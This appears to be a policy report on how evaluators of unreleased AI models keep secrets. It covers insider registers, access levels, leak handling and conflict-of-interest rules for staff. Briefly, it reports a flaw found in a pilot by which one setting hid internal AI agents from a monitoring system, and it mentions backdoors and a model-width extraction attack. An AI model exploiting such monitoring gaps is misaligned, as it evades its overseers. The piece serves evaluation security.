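The first week begins on Monday 11 January 2027, when Ostler's evaluation manager phones the director. The director stops the caller from going into detail and brings in the control officer, who opens a register and chooses the code name "tidy-walrus". On Wednesday the officer asks four researchers whether they will accept confidential information about an unreleased model, without saying whose it is. One declines because she is about to publish a forecast, and another researcher takes her place. The four who accept learn Ostler's name on Thursday.

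**In week two,** Saltmarsh's outside lawyer checks the contract, and the director signs it. Ostler decides which versions of the model to provide, and the lead tester decides which tests to run. The systems administrator sets up the accounts and goes on the register, because an administrator can open every transcript.

In week three, on 25 January, the team starts a planned 10 business days of testing. The model scores 71% on a test where the best public model scores 40%. The lead tester suspects a fault and asks a researcher outside the team to check the scoring code, without showing her any results. The researcher finds a bug, and the corrected score is 64%.

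On Monday of week four, Ostler tells the director, the control officer and the lead tester that it will launch the model on 18 February, so they can time their report. On Wednesday the date appears online.

**Week five.** The team finishes on Monday 8 February, one working day late. The next morning the control officer tries the old access key to confirm it no longer works. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose as one of seven categories of security risk. The editor then sees the draft report, which goes to Ostler on Thursday. Ostler asks Saltmarsh to remove a safeguard's failure rate and a description of a training method. The contract follows SecureBio's principles, so the director removes the description but keeps the failure rate.

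**Week six.** Ostler launches the model on Thursday 18 February, and Saltmarsh publishes its report. On Friday the control officer compares the register with what Ostler has made public and sends Ostler a list of topics that staff may now discuss. Ostler confirms the list in writing. The testers still can't talk about a bypass that Ostler hasn't fixed or about results from the helpful-only version. The officer sets a date in May to review those restrictions.

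The register looks like this, except that the real one would have a separate line for each person:

| Date and time | Who | What they learned | Why | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Jan, 10:05 | Director | Ostler has an unreleased model | Took the first call | Ostler |
| 11 Jan, 10:40 | Control officer | The same | Keeps the register | Director |
| 14 Jan, 15:00 | Lead tester, three other testers | Ostler's name; test results from 25 January | To run the tests | Control officer |
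| 20 Jan, 09:15 | Systems administrator | Ostler's name; can open all transcripts | To set up accounts | Control officer |
| 1 Feb, 11:30 | Director, control officer, lead tester | Launch date | To time the report | Ostler |
| 3 Feb, 17:50 | Three other testers, systems administrator | Launch date | Calendar mistake | Nobody |
| 3 Feb, 17:50 | Editor, four remaining researchers | Could work out Ostler's name and the launch date | Calendar mistake and online rumour | Nobody |
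| 9 Feb, 10:00 | Editor | Draft findings | To edit the report | Control officer |
| 19 Feb, 14:00 | Everyone above | May discuss Ostler's name, the launch date and published results | Model is public | Ostler and control officer |

### What to do about the suspected leak

At 4:20 pm on Wednesday 3 February, the price of a contract on Ostler launching a model by the end of the month jumps from 30 to 62 cents. Ten minutes later, an anonymous account posts that the model "ships on the 18th". The control officer has an alert set for the contract and sees both.

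The officer saves the post and notes the times, but doesn't ask the whole office who has been talking about the 18th. Asking would confirm the date to nine people who aren't supposed to know it.

The officer then suspends the team's access to the model, without needing anyone else's approval. Whoever leaked the date may not have leaked a key, but nobody yet knows what else has got out. The officer phones Ostler by 5 pm, before Saltmarsh has any answers, because Ostler may want to change its launch plans that evening.

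METR's response to its stolen key followed similar steps. METR reported that it revoked all of the affected researcher's access, copied the contents of the compromised server and the researcher's laptop, wiped the laptop, and replaced the credentials. It also told the AI company whose models the key gave access to, and had an outside security firm check its findings. Copying a machine before wiping it preserves any evidence on it.

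METR had a different problem in May, when somebody warned it that hackers were targeting it. While it investigated, it shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. A few days later it restored one service without noticing a bug that could have exposed unpublished results. An outside researcher eventually found the bug, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it. An evaluator should therefore treat reopening as a separate decision and have somebody check each service before restoring it.

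Saltmarsh's register lists three people who know the launch date. Two of them are the director and the control officer, so a board member questions all three. About 200 people at Ostler also know the date. If all of these people were equally likely to have leaked it, the chance that the leak came from Saltmarsh would be 1.5%.

But the register is incomplete. At 5:50 pm the lead tester remembers writing "tidy-walrus goes public" on the shared office calendar. The other testers and the systems administrator know whose model that is, so they could have learned the date. The other five staff knew only the code name, but the rumour links the same date to Ostler, so they can now work out whose model it is. The officer adds all nine people to the register. But only seven people at Saltmarsh could have known the date before it appeared online, so the same calculation now gives 3.4%.

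Journalists call that evening. Fenwick advises companies to involve lawyers before making any public statement about a possible leak. Saltmarsh's lawyer approves its usual answer, that it never comments on whether it is working with a particular developer. Saltmarsh has to give that answer even when a rumour is false. If it normally denied false rumours, journalists would take a refusal to comment as confirmation.

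Ostler keeps the launch date and reports the trades to the exchange. It issues new keys on Thursday evening and gives the testers an extra day. Nobody finds the source. The control officer records the calendar mistake, and Saltmarsh doesn't punish the lead tester for admitting it, because punishment would make staff less likely to report the next one.

The barrier takes about 10 person-days of Saltmarsh's time over the six weeks. The control officer spends three days on routine work and two on the leak, training takes the team one day in total, and the four testers each lose a day. That is under 3% of the nonprofit's working time, but a quarter of the 40 person-days the team planned for testing.

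### Five settings

**An AI company's own test team** gains the most from a shorter list, because hundreds of colleagues may know something about the next model. Employees who use the model every day will learn its abilities, but the company can restrict knowledge of the launch date and any unfixed safety failures to much smaller groups. The list should also include executives and staff who talk to investors, since banks often failed to record what their senior people knew.

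**A nonprofit** can use Saltmarsh's arrangements, but they are a relatively heavy burden for such a small organisation, and its researchers can no longer ask the person at the next desk for help.

**A consultancy** is the most like a bank, because other parts of the firm could profit from what its evaluators know. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Fortune (2026) reported that Accenture also has teams that specialise in OpenAI's technology.

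The evaluators at Faculty, Accenture's AI business, need their own managers, and their pay shouldn't depend on Accenture's sales of any developer's models. Anthropic says they will be able to observe models during training, so they may know about a model months before its launch. Accenture's consultants can still tell the evaluators how businesses use AI, but the evaluators' questions could reveal confidential information. If they suddenly asked how clients supervise agents that run for three days, the consultants could guess what the next model can do. Regular written briefings from the consultants on a fixed set of subjects would avoid this.

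**A government institute** may already have vetted staff and rules for handling secrets. Its main problem is controlling who sees results elsewhere in government. The control officer should ask for a written reason before any official outside the institute sees a result, and record every official who does. In an emergency, the institute should warn people immediately and complete the register afterwards. These suggestions come from finance because Hurel and colleagues did not consider testing by government regulators.

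**A lone red-teamer** has no colleagues to separate. The developer has to keep the register and provide a contact who answers quickly if something goes wrong. The contact could be the dedicated liaison that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments. The red-teamer should keep a short log of what they learned and whom they told. The developer should also name another tester the red-teamer can discuss findings with, because someone working alone may mistake a faulty test for a dangerous model.

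No evaluator appears to have published what its controls cost in working hours, so the times below are rough estimates. The minimum for each setting is:

| Setting | Controls with a published source | Controls inferred from finance | Staff time | Lost collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company test team | Need-to-know groups; access that expires | Register that includes executives; control officer outside research and sales; separate group for launch dates | Two full-time staff | Teams can't freely read each other's results |
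| Nonprofit | Need-to-know groups; code names; log of mistakes | Register; part-time control officer; consent before wall-crossing; written release | 4 person-days per six-week test, or 10 with a suspected leak | Fewer colleagues can check a surprising result |
| Consultancy | Need-to-know groups; access that expires | The nonprofit's inferred controls; separate managers and pay; compliance approval before moving to client work | One full-time officer for 20 evaluators | Evaluators can't ask consultants about specific problems |
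| Government institute | None specific to government | Register that covers other departments; written requests for results; emergency exception | Half a full-time job | Other departments get non-urgent results later |
| Lone red-teamer | Access that expires; a liaison at the developer | Register kept by the developer; personal log; one approved person to consult | Two hours a week, plus a day of the liaison's time | Almost nobody can offer a second opinion |

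## How can evaluators test a model without carrying its secrets away?

An insider register records who knows a secret, but it doesn't stop a tester from saving a transcript on a laptop and then losing the laptop. The damage from such a loss depends mostly on how much access the developer gave the tester, but also on where the tester worked and who owned the laptop.

### What a leak would expose at each level of access

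In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it. A black-box evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a nearly complete one.

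| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, including from checkpoints and helpful-only versions; the model's reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | The developer's standing instructions to the model; topics left out of its training; how well the filters perform | Scores, hazardous answers, gaps in the filters |
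| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus retraining on the evaluator's own examples and the probability of each possible next word | AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | Ways to train the safeguards away; the model's approximate size and design |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus the model's internal activity and direct access to the filters | AL2, plus the contents of the training data, full internal test reports and the attack prompts used in safety training | Training methods, detailed help for attackers, possibly parts of the model itself |

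The levels reflect the developer's commercial risk better than the risk to the public. Even AL1 includes helpful-only versions of the model, whose answers may be more dangerous than any information about its design.

At AL2, an evaluator can work out the width of the model's internal layers, a secret that the developer never showed them. A language model calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 8,000, so the scores can't all vary independently. Someone who collects a little over 8,000 complete sets of scores and calculates how many are independent will get about 8,000, which is the width. Nicholas Carlini and others published an attack of this kind in 2024. Adding noise to the scores makes the attack harder, but also makes the evaluator's measurements less precise.

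AL3 might let an attacker reconstruct some of the model's weights. The developer can reduce this risk by running white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. As of January, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so the warnings come from laboratory research rather than experience. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 safely.

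The labels are not yet precise enough to put in a contract. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels, but they put the model's raw reasoning in AL2 instead of AL1 and include the weights in AL3. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "AL2" could therefore mean different things, so they should list each item of access.

### Remote or on-site?

To test a model remotely, an evaluator needs a key that works over the internet, and anyone who steals it can use it too. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers first get into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. The thief who used METR's stolen key only had access to public models. With deeper access, a thief might be able to remove a model's safety controls or insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that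 a secret trigger sets off.

The paper argues that on-site work can allow deeper access under stronger security because the developer controls the room, the laptop and the network. An evaluator in the developer's office can examine a sensitive system that isn't connected to the internet.

METR had this kind of access during a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. It found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, so the monitoring system was much less likely to check them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, the finding was dangerous to leak because it amounted to instructions for hiding an agent from its monitors.

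On-site evaluators see and overhear more than their review requires. A messaging channel about safety may also contain personal information or business strategy. Evaluators also pick up tacit knowledge, such as how engineers get better performance out of an agent, which the developer can't redact because no one wrote it down. The developer can seat evaluators away from teams outside the review, but this removes some of the casual conversation that makes on-site work useful. Employees may also become more guarded or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't read.

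Whether on-site testing is more secure than remote testing depends on the access the evaluator needs. Examining training systems or safety filters directly is probably safer in the developer's office than over the internet. If a biosecurity group only needs to ask a model 500 questions, remote testing exposes less, because the group's staff never enter the developer's building. Nobody has published leak rates for either arrangement, so the case for on-site work rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

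### How other inspectors handle secrets

Charnock and colleagues cite several fields where outsiders routinely inspect confidential systems. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the bank must provide secured offices with individual workstations in a lockable room. Inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. The scope and timetable are set in advance, and team members from outside the central bank sign their own confidentiality agreements.

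Patent cases have stricter rules on copying. Under a model order from the federal court in Northern California, reviewers for one side read the other side's source code on the owner's secured computers at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They can't take electronic copies away, and a log records every inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" inside facilities the country has declared, and the country's representatives may accompany them. The country must also consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

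Classified facilities restrict what visitors bring in as well as what they take out. In American buildings accredited for sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely guarded intelligence, visitors hand over their personal electronic devices, and cleared staff escort anyone without clearance at all times.

The patent rules are an encouraging precedent for AI because they require an owner to show its most valuable code to reviewers who work for its opponent. But a read-only account, which is enough for those reviewers, doesn't let a red-teamer attack a system. The developer could provide a separate copy for evaluators to break, but its internal systems change constantly, so the copy may soon be out of date.

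The nuclear rules would need more changes. Following up unexpected findings is one of the main reasons for an evaluator to be on-site, and a fixed list of places to inspect would prevent that. A developer that could reject individual evaluators might reject its critics, so it should have to give a written reason for each rejection. Unlike banks, which can't refuse a central bank inspection, most AI developers still host evaluators voluntarily and can make the conditions so inconvenient that the work suffers.

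### What each control prevents

The main controls address different failures, and each has an obvious gap:

| Control | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed device | A tester's lost or infected laptop exposes transcripts | The tester photographs the screen |
| Least-privilege account, which opens only what the task requires | A thief or a curious tester explores unrelated systems | The tester misuses something the task does require |
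| Expiring credentials | Someone uses an old key months after the test | Someone uses material saved before the key expired |
| Activity log | Misuse goes unnoticed, or nobody can reconstruct it | Nobody reads the log |
| Reviewed or escrowed notes | Confidential details leave in a notebook | The tester remembers them |
| Limits on copies | One transcript ends up on ten computers | The tester retypes the important part |
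| Deletion date | A break-in exposes tests from years ago | Someone forgot about a second copy |

Some of these measures take little effort, such as setting an access key to expire when the test ends. A 90-day key for a two-week test exposes the developer to 76 days of unnecessary risk. But tests can overrun, as Saltmarsh's did by a day, so someone at the developer has to be able to extend a key quickly.

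Least privilege is harder to apply to an embedded evaluator, because part of the job is to find problems that nobody anticipated. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the evaluator the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer should grant further requests for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator.

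Controls on notes can undermine an evaluator's independence. If the developer's lawyers read every page, they will see half-formed criticisms and can prepare a reply before the evaluator has finished investigating. A neutral party, such as an outside law firm, could hold the notes in escrow instead. The evaluator could write the report on-site, and the developer could check only the finished draft for confidential details. Secure facilities for health research work similarly. Researchers analyse patients' records on a protected system, and staff screen the results before releasing them.

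Deleting records by a set date protects secrets, but it also destroys transcripts the evaluator may need if a developer disputes a finding six months after publication. One solution is for both sides to delete their working copies soon after the report and leave a single encrypted copy in escrow for an agreed period. A court could still order them to hand over that copy, as a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator that expects a lawsuit can't delete the relevant records, even if its contract requires it.

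### Disguised names and marked documents

The AI Security Institute used two sets of code names in its early testing, one for the main AI companies and one for individual pre-release tests. Someone who sees a test's code name can't tell which company it involves or connect it to the next test. The company code names are riskier because the institute reuses them. If an outsider learns that "Granite" (an invented example) means OpenAI, every old message that mentions Granite becomes easier to understand.

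Code names make a leak less informative, and individually marked documents help trace its source. Suppose a developer sends a test report to 200 people. It picks ten places where the wording can change without affecting the meaning, such as "about" or "roughly", and gives each person a different combination. With two options in each place, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If a newspaper prints the whole report, the developer can look up whose copy it was, but a single paragraph with three of the marks would only narrow the search to about 25 people.

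Two recipients can defeat some of the marks by comparing their copies. They will typically find five differences, which they can reword. The other five marks will still match both of them and, by chance, about six other people, leaving the developer with roughly eight suspects.

A leaker working alone can avoid the marks that identify their copy by summarising the report, which an AI model can do in seconds. Marks also don't help when someone reads a score and uses it to place a bet. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, and its owner may have leaked it, left it on a shared screen or had it stolen. A developer should never mark copies by changing the results, because someone might make a safety decision using the wrong number.

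No AI developer or evaluator appears to have described marking its test reports this way. Marking would be more useful inside a large developer than at a small evaluator, where a register already narrows the search for a leak's source to a few people.

### Keeping test questions from the developer

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a test, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. A developer could also block the attacks a red-teamer tried without fixing the underlying weakness.

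The AI Security Institute wants to tell companies enough for them to trust its results and fix problems, without revealing its full method. One example it gives of how to protect its tests is a non-logging guarantee, a promise that the developer will not record the evaluator's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI's zero-data retention serves much the same purpose. The questions still pass through the developer's computers, though, and an evaluator can't easily check that nobody kept them.

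These arrangements conflict with the activity logs that help a developer catch misuse. Suppose an evaluator sends 40,000 prompts a day to a helpful-only model, and someone who has stolen the evaluator's key sends another 50 about making a nerve agent. The developer could find those 50 by searching a full log. If the developer recorded only the number of prompts, an increase of about 0.1% wouldn't stand out.

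The developer could instead record who connected, when, from which network and how much they used the model, but not what they wrote. This would probably reveal a thief on an unfamiliar network, but not one who had taken over the evaluator's own computer. The evaluator could keep an encrypted log of everything and agree to search it if either side suspects theft. That log would contain every test question and every hazardous answer, so the evaluator would have to guard it carefully. An automatic alarm for dangerous prompts would be less useful, because a test of dangerous abilities would set it off constantly.

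A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read, might eventually remove much of the conflict. An evaluator could run a test inside it without showing the developer the questions or taking a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Until these tools improve, splitting the records between the two sides seems the best compromise.

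On-site testing makes this problem worse. A company-managed laptop protects the company's secrets, but it may also let the company record everything the evaluator types. Evaluators would be even more exposed if they handed over their tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints, because the developer would see the whole test without having to share the model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research has suggested this arrangement as a first step towards examining models during training.

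Evaluators can limit the damage from a leak by holding some questions back. If a later model scores 80% on questions the developer has seen and 55% on equally difficult questions that were held back, the first set most likely leaked into the model's training. Evaluators can also put a unique string of random characters in the test file, as some benchmark authors do. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably included the test. This check fails if someone removed the string before training.

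### The developer's own leaks

Strict rules for evaluators would not have kept Anthropic's draft Mythos announcement out of a publicly readable web system. Controls on its vendors' accounts evidently didn't keep an online group out of Mythos Preview. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, in March 2026. Before a developer imposes rules such as confiscating evaluators' phones, it should check what its own staff and suppliers can expose.

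Each contractor's account should belong to one named person, work only on an approved device, and expire when the job ends. The system should also check permissions separately for each model, so that someone who guesses where a model is stored can't open it without permission.

### What evaluators remember

Device controls can't erase what a person remembers. An evaluator can return the laptop, hand over every note and lose access to the building, and still know that the next model is much better at hacking than anything on the market.

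Device controls work best for secrets that are too large to memorise, such as a model's weights, a training dataset or 10,000 transcripts. Citing Apollo Research, Charnock and colleagues say that the practice tasks used to train models are mainly sensitive in bulk, so an evaluator could safely examine a random sample. But traders and gamblers mostly want short secrets, such as a launch date or a single score, and a competitor might learn a lot from one sentence about a training method.

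The developer can protect a short secret, such as the launch date, only by limiting who hears it, so its staff should not mention the date to testers who don't need it.

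## Should evaluators be allowed to invest, bet or join a competitor?

Even after returning their work laptops, evaluators can make money from scores they remember. An evaluation organisation therefore needs rules about what its staff invest in, what they bet on and where they work next.

Restricting evaluators' investments is meant to stop them from trading on secret results and to keep their investments from biasing their judgement. The first risk arises only when they buy or sell, but the second lasts as long as they own the shares. A rule that reduces the first risk can make the second worse. If a nonprofit forbids a tester to sell shares during a test, she can't profit from what she learns, but she has to write her report knowing that it could change the value of shares she can't sell. Ideally, she should sell them before anyone tells her about the model.

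### Six rules for one evaluator

Mira is an invented researcher at Saltmarsh, the nonprofit in the earlier example. She has $100,000 in an index fund, $20,000 in a chipmaker's shares and $200,000 in shares of Kestrel, an AI developer where she used to work. Saltmarsh wants her to test the next model from Ostler, one of Kestrel's rivals. Suppose a strong model from Ostler would raise the chipmaker's shares by 3% and the index fund by 0.04%, but lower Kestrel's shares by 4%. If the model were strong, Mira would gain $600 on the chipmaker and $40 on the fund, but lose $8,000 on Kestrel.

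She could avoid that loss by selling her Kestrel shares before Ostler's launch. She would also benefit if a harsh report persuaded Ostler to delay the model. The shares therefore create both risks, even though she owns none in the company she is testing.

| Rule | What Mira does | Could she trade on the result? | Could her investments bias her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban on AI-related shares | Sells the chipmaker and Kestrel, and perhaps the index fund | Only in companies nobody thought of as AI-related | Hardly |
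| Restricted list | Keeps everything, but can't trade the chipmaker or Kestrel | Only in companies missing from the list | Yes |
| Advance approval of trades | Asks the control officer before each trade | Only if the officer misjudges a request or she hides an account | Yes |
| Broad funds only | Sells the chipmaker and Kestrel, and keeps the index fund | Hardly | A little |
| Blind trust | Gives everything to an independent trustee | No, if the trustee tells her nothing and takes no instructions | Yes, until the trustee sells Kestrel |
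| Preset selling plan | Has a broker sell a tenth of her Kestrel shares each month | Not with the shares in the plan | Yes, but less each month |

A total ban is hard to apply. Large index funds hold Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so a literal ban would leave Mira with little except bonds and cash. Selling her Kestrel shares could also mean a large tax bill. US officials who must sell shares because of a conflict can often defer the tax, but an employee of a nonprofit can't. If Kestrel were still a private company, she might not be able to sell at all.

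Requiring advance approval for trades can itself leak information. If the control officer normally approves trades in security companies and then refuses one, the employee learns something about a colleague's test. Saltmarsh could avoid this by approving trades only when it holds no unpublished results, but an evaluator with overlapping projects might hold unpublished results all year.

A blind trust would not help Mira much at first, because she knows what she put into it. For this reason, US ethics rules treat an official as still having an interest in the original shares until the trustee reports selling them. The legal fees also make little sense for someone with $320,000.

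Limiting staff to broad funds works best. Mira would have only $40 at stake in the result, and Saltmarsh wouldn't have to examine each trade. She would still have a stake in the industry as a whole. If AI companies made up a third of her fund and a safety scandal cut their value by 30%, she would lose $10,000. But most people with a pension have a similar stake, including the officials who might replace her.

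The rule should exclude funds that cover only one industry. Saltmarsh should ask Mira to sell her other shares before she hears about Ostler's model. If she can't sell them all at once, she could sell them under a preset plan and stay off tests of Kestrel and its rivals until the sales are finished.

### Nobody can list every affected company

If Saltmarsh let staff own any shares except those its work could affect, it would have to predict which companies a general-purpose model will help or harm. Professional investors couldn't agree on this even after the Mythos draft leaked.

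A model can both hurt and help the same company. A security firm might lose customers to a model that finds software flaws, but it might also use that model to improve its own product. In other industries, a model that writes good code could hurt outsourcing companies and help their customers, and one that designs proteins could change the prospects of a small drug company that no evaluator has heard of.

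A list of prohibited investments that covered all of this would include hundreds of companies and need constant revision. Staff would have little left to buy except broad funds, so a list of permitted investments would be simpler.

### Anthropic's rule and its own employees

Anthropic's condition that outside evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't cover Mira's shares in a rival. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic's own testers, many of whom presumably own Anthropic shares as employees.

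In a forum comment, aysja argues that company evaluators *should* have as much at stake as other employees, because people then have more reason to believe them when they recommend something that would lower the value of their shares. This is true of warnings, but the same financial stake makes an evaluator's reassurance less convincing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A neutral evaluator flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 safe models, so 67% of the warnings are correct. An evaluator with shares is more reluctant to warn and flags only 60 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. This raises the share of correct warnings to 87%, but it makes the safety test worse overall because 40 dangerous models get through instead of 10.

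Anthropic applies a stricter standard to some of the people who oversee it. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed nine days before the company's shares began trading, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust can generally elect a majority of the company's directors.

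*Easy Prediction for 2026*, an article from Intelligize, which provides research on SEC filings, cites reports that Anthropic, before it listed, was considering making all employees, not just executives, sell shares through preset plans. Such plans suit an AI developer better than the usual trading windows after quarterly results.

An employee still has to set up the plan without knowing anything material. Under the SEC's rules, directors and officers then wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and other employees wait 30. The first requirement is awkward at a company whose staff use unreleased models every day, since many of them will know something material whenever they sign. Anthropic could open enrolment just after a major launch, when employees know fewer secrets, though some would already know about the next model.

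Employees may also be able to profit by cancelling a plan. Someone who has arranged to sell 1,000 shares in June could cancel the sale after learning in May that the next model is superb. Cancelling is not itself a trade, but it can cast doubt on whether the person set up the plan in good faith. A company can reduce this risk by requiring approval for cancellations and making the employee wait before starting another plan.

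### Betting is easier to ban

Preset share plans don't stop an employee from betting on a launch date in a prediction market. Companies have begun to write separate rules for these bets, and Intelligize describes two approaches. OpenAI and United Airlines ban only bets in which inside knowledge gives the employee an unfair advantage. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson bans any prediction-market position connected to the company, and the code of conduct at Seagate, a hard-drive maker, bans speculation about Seagate on Polymarket and Kalshi.

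Smith & Wesson's stricter rule is easier to enforce because the company only has to find out that an employee placed a bet. OpenAI also has to find out what the employee knew at the time.

An evaluator's rule should cover prediction-market contracts about any AI model or developer. Copying Smith & Wesson's wording would not be enough, because nobody runs a market on Saltmarsh. A tester who knows that Ostler's model is excellent could still bet against Kestrel in a market on which company will have the best model next month. A ban this broad is a small burden on staff, who don't need prediction markets to save for retirement.

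Unpaid public forecasts can also reveal secrets, and they are harder to deal with because forecasting AI progress is part of some evaluators' jobs. Saltmarsh could require researchers to freeze their public forecasts before they learn about a model and update them only after its launch. If researchers stopped updating only during tests, their sudden silence would suggest that a test was under way, so all staff except those who know something secret should update their forecasts on the same fixed dates.

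The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quoted by Intelligize, recommends that employees in sensitive roles disclose their prediction-market accounts. An employee could still hide an anonymous wallet, but if the employer found out, the false declaration would be a clear reason to dismiss them.

### What evaluation organisations have published

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models.

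Apollo Research prefers to charge its clients a market price. It refuses pay that depends on the result, and doesn't accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff who have a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to please a client, but Apollo may still want the client to hire it again.

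The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, relies more on disclosure. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI would still have good reason to ask what a shareholder can learn from Goodfire's management.

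Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation appears to have published conflict-of-interest rules specifically for people who test models, but general rules for public servants apply. A US federal employee can't work on a matter that would affect their finances or their spouse's, with exemptions for diversified funds and small holdings. British civil servants must declare relevant business interests, including shares.

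| Organisation | Shares | Bets | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest; Anthropic's no-equity condition also applies there | Warns staff about forecasting on prediction markets | No funding; accepts free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Excludes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation | No published rule found | Market-rate fees that don't depend on the result |
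| AI Evaluator Forum | Requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | No published rule found | The assessed company can't have financial control |
| Epoch AI, which compares models' abilities | No published rule found | No published rule found | No published rule found |
| UK and US government institutes | General public-service rules | No rule specific to AI testing found | Not applicable to staff; no institute policy found |

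### Joining the company you tested, or its rival

A job offer can bias an evaluator more than shares can. If Ostler offers Mira an extra $300,000 a year, the offer is worth far more than her stake in Kestrel.

AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but it doesn't ask about recent or future jobs. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for which METR disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR could still answer "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

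US law forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with about a job, so a tester at the government's institute would have to step aside during such talks. Private evaluators could easily adopt the same rule, since they would lose only one tester for one project. METR's disclosure was honest, but it left readers to guess whether the job talks had influenced the work.

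US law also restricts what some inspectors can do after they leave their jobs. A senior bank examiner who had continuing responsibility for a particular bank for at least two months of their final year can't take a paid job there for one year after leaving. For auditors, a similar rule restricts the accounting firm, which generally can't audit a company if someone who worked on that company's audit becomes its finance chief or takes another senior financial role there within a year.

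Neither limit is mainly meant to protect secrets. The law prevents a bank from rewarding a lenient examiner with a job, but the examiner can immediately join a rival bank with everything they remember. An AI evaluator who joins the developer they tested raises the same concern about leniency, but one who joins a competitor creates a greater risk of a leak.

Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the possible protections for embedded assessments. These periods bar evaluators from taking certain jobs for a time after an assignment ends.

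Making evaluators wait a long time before joining an AI developer would waste scarce expertise. Suppose 200 people can do this work and 30 of them move to AI developers each year. With a 12-month wait, about 30 people would be idle at any time. A three-month wait would reduce that to seven or eight, and would outlast most secrets about scores and launch dates. Secrets about training methods would last longer than three months, but they might last longer than 12 too. The best experts might also refuse to become evaluators if they had to wait a year to start their next job.

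Three months therefore seems a reasonable limit for ordinary testers. A longer wait might be justified for the few embedded evaluators who learn how a developer trains its models. The restriction should apply only to the developer they tested and its direct competitors, so that evaluators can still move to a university, a government or another evaluation organization.

Private contracts may not be able to impose even that. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. The bank examiner's limit doesn't have this problem because Congress wrote it into law. Saltmarsh could instead use a three-month paid notice period, during which Mira remains an employee but has no access to new secrets. At a salary of $240,000 a year, that would cost $60,000, which is a lot for a 12-person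 nonprofit.

People also often move from developers to evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently joined METR, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluation work. They have a point, since somebody who has built a monitoring system will probably find its weaknesses faster.

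A rule from medicine would preserve some of that expertise. Bak-Coleman cites American heart associations that let guideline panellists with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on related recommendations. A former Anthropic engineer could likewise explain the company's systems to METR's team without helping decide the verdict. This would reduce bias, but the engineer would still hear the team's secrets.

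### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

METR's independence as an evaluator is disputed. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

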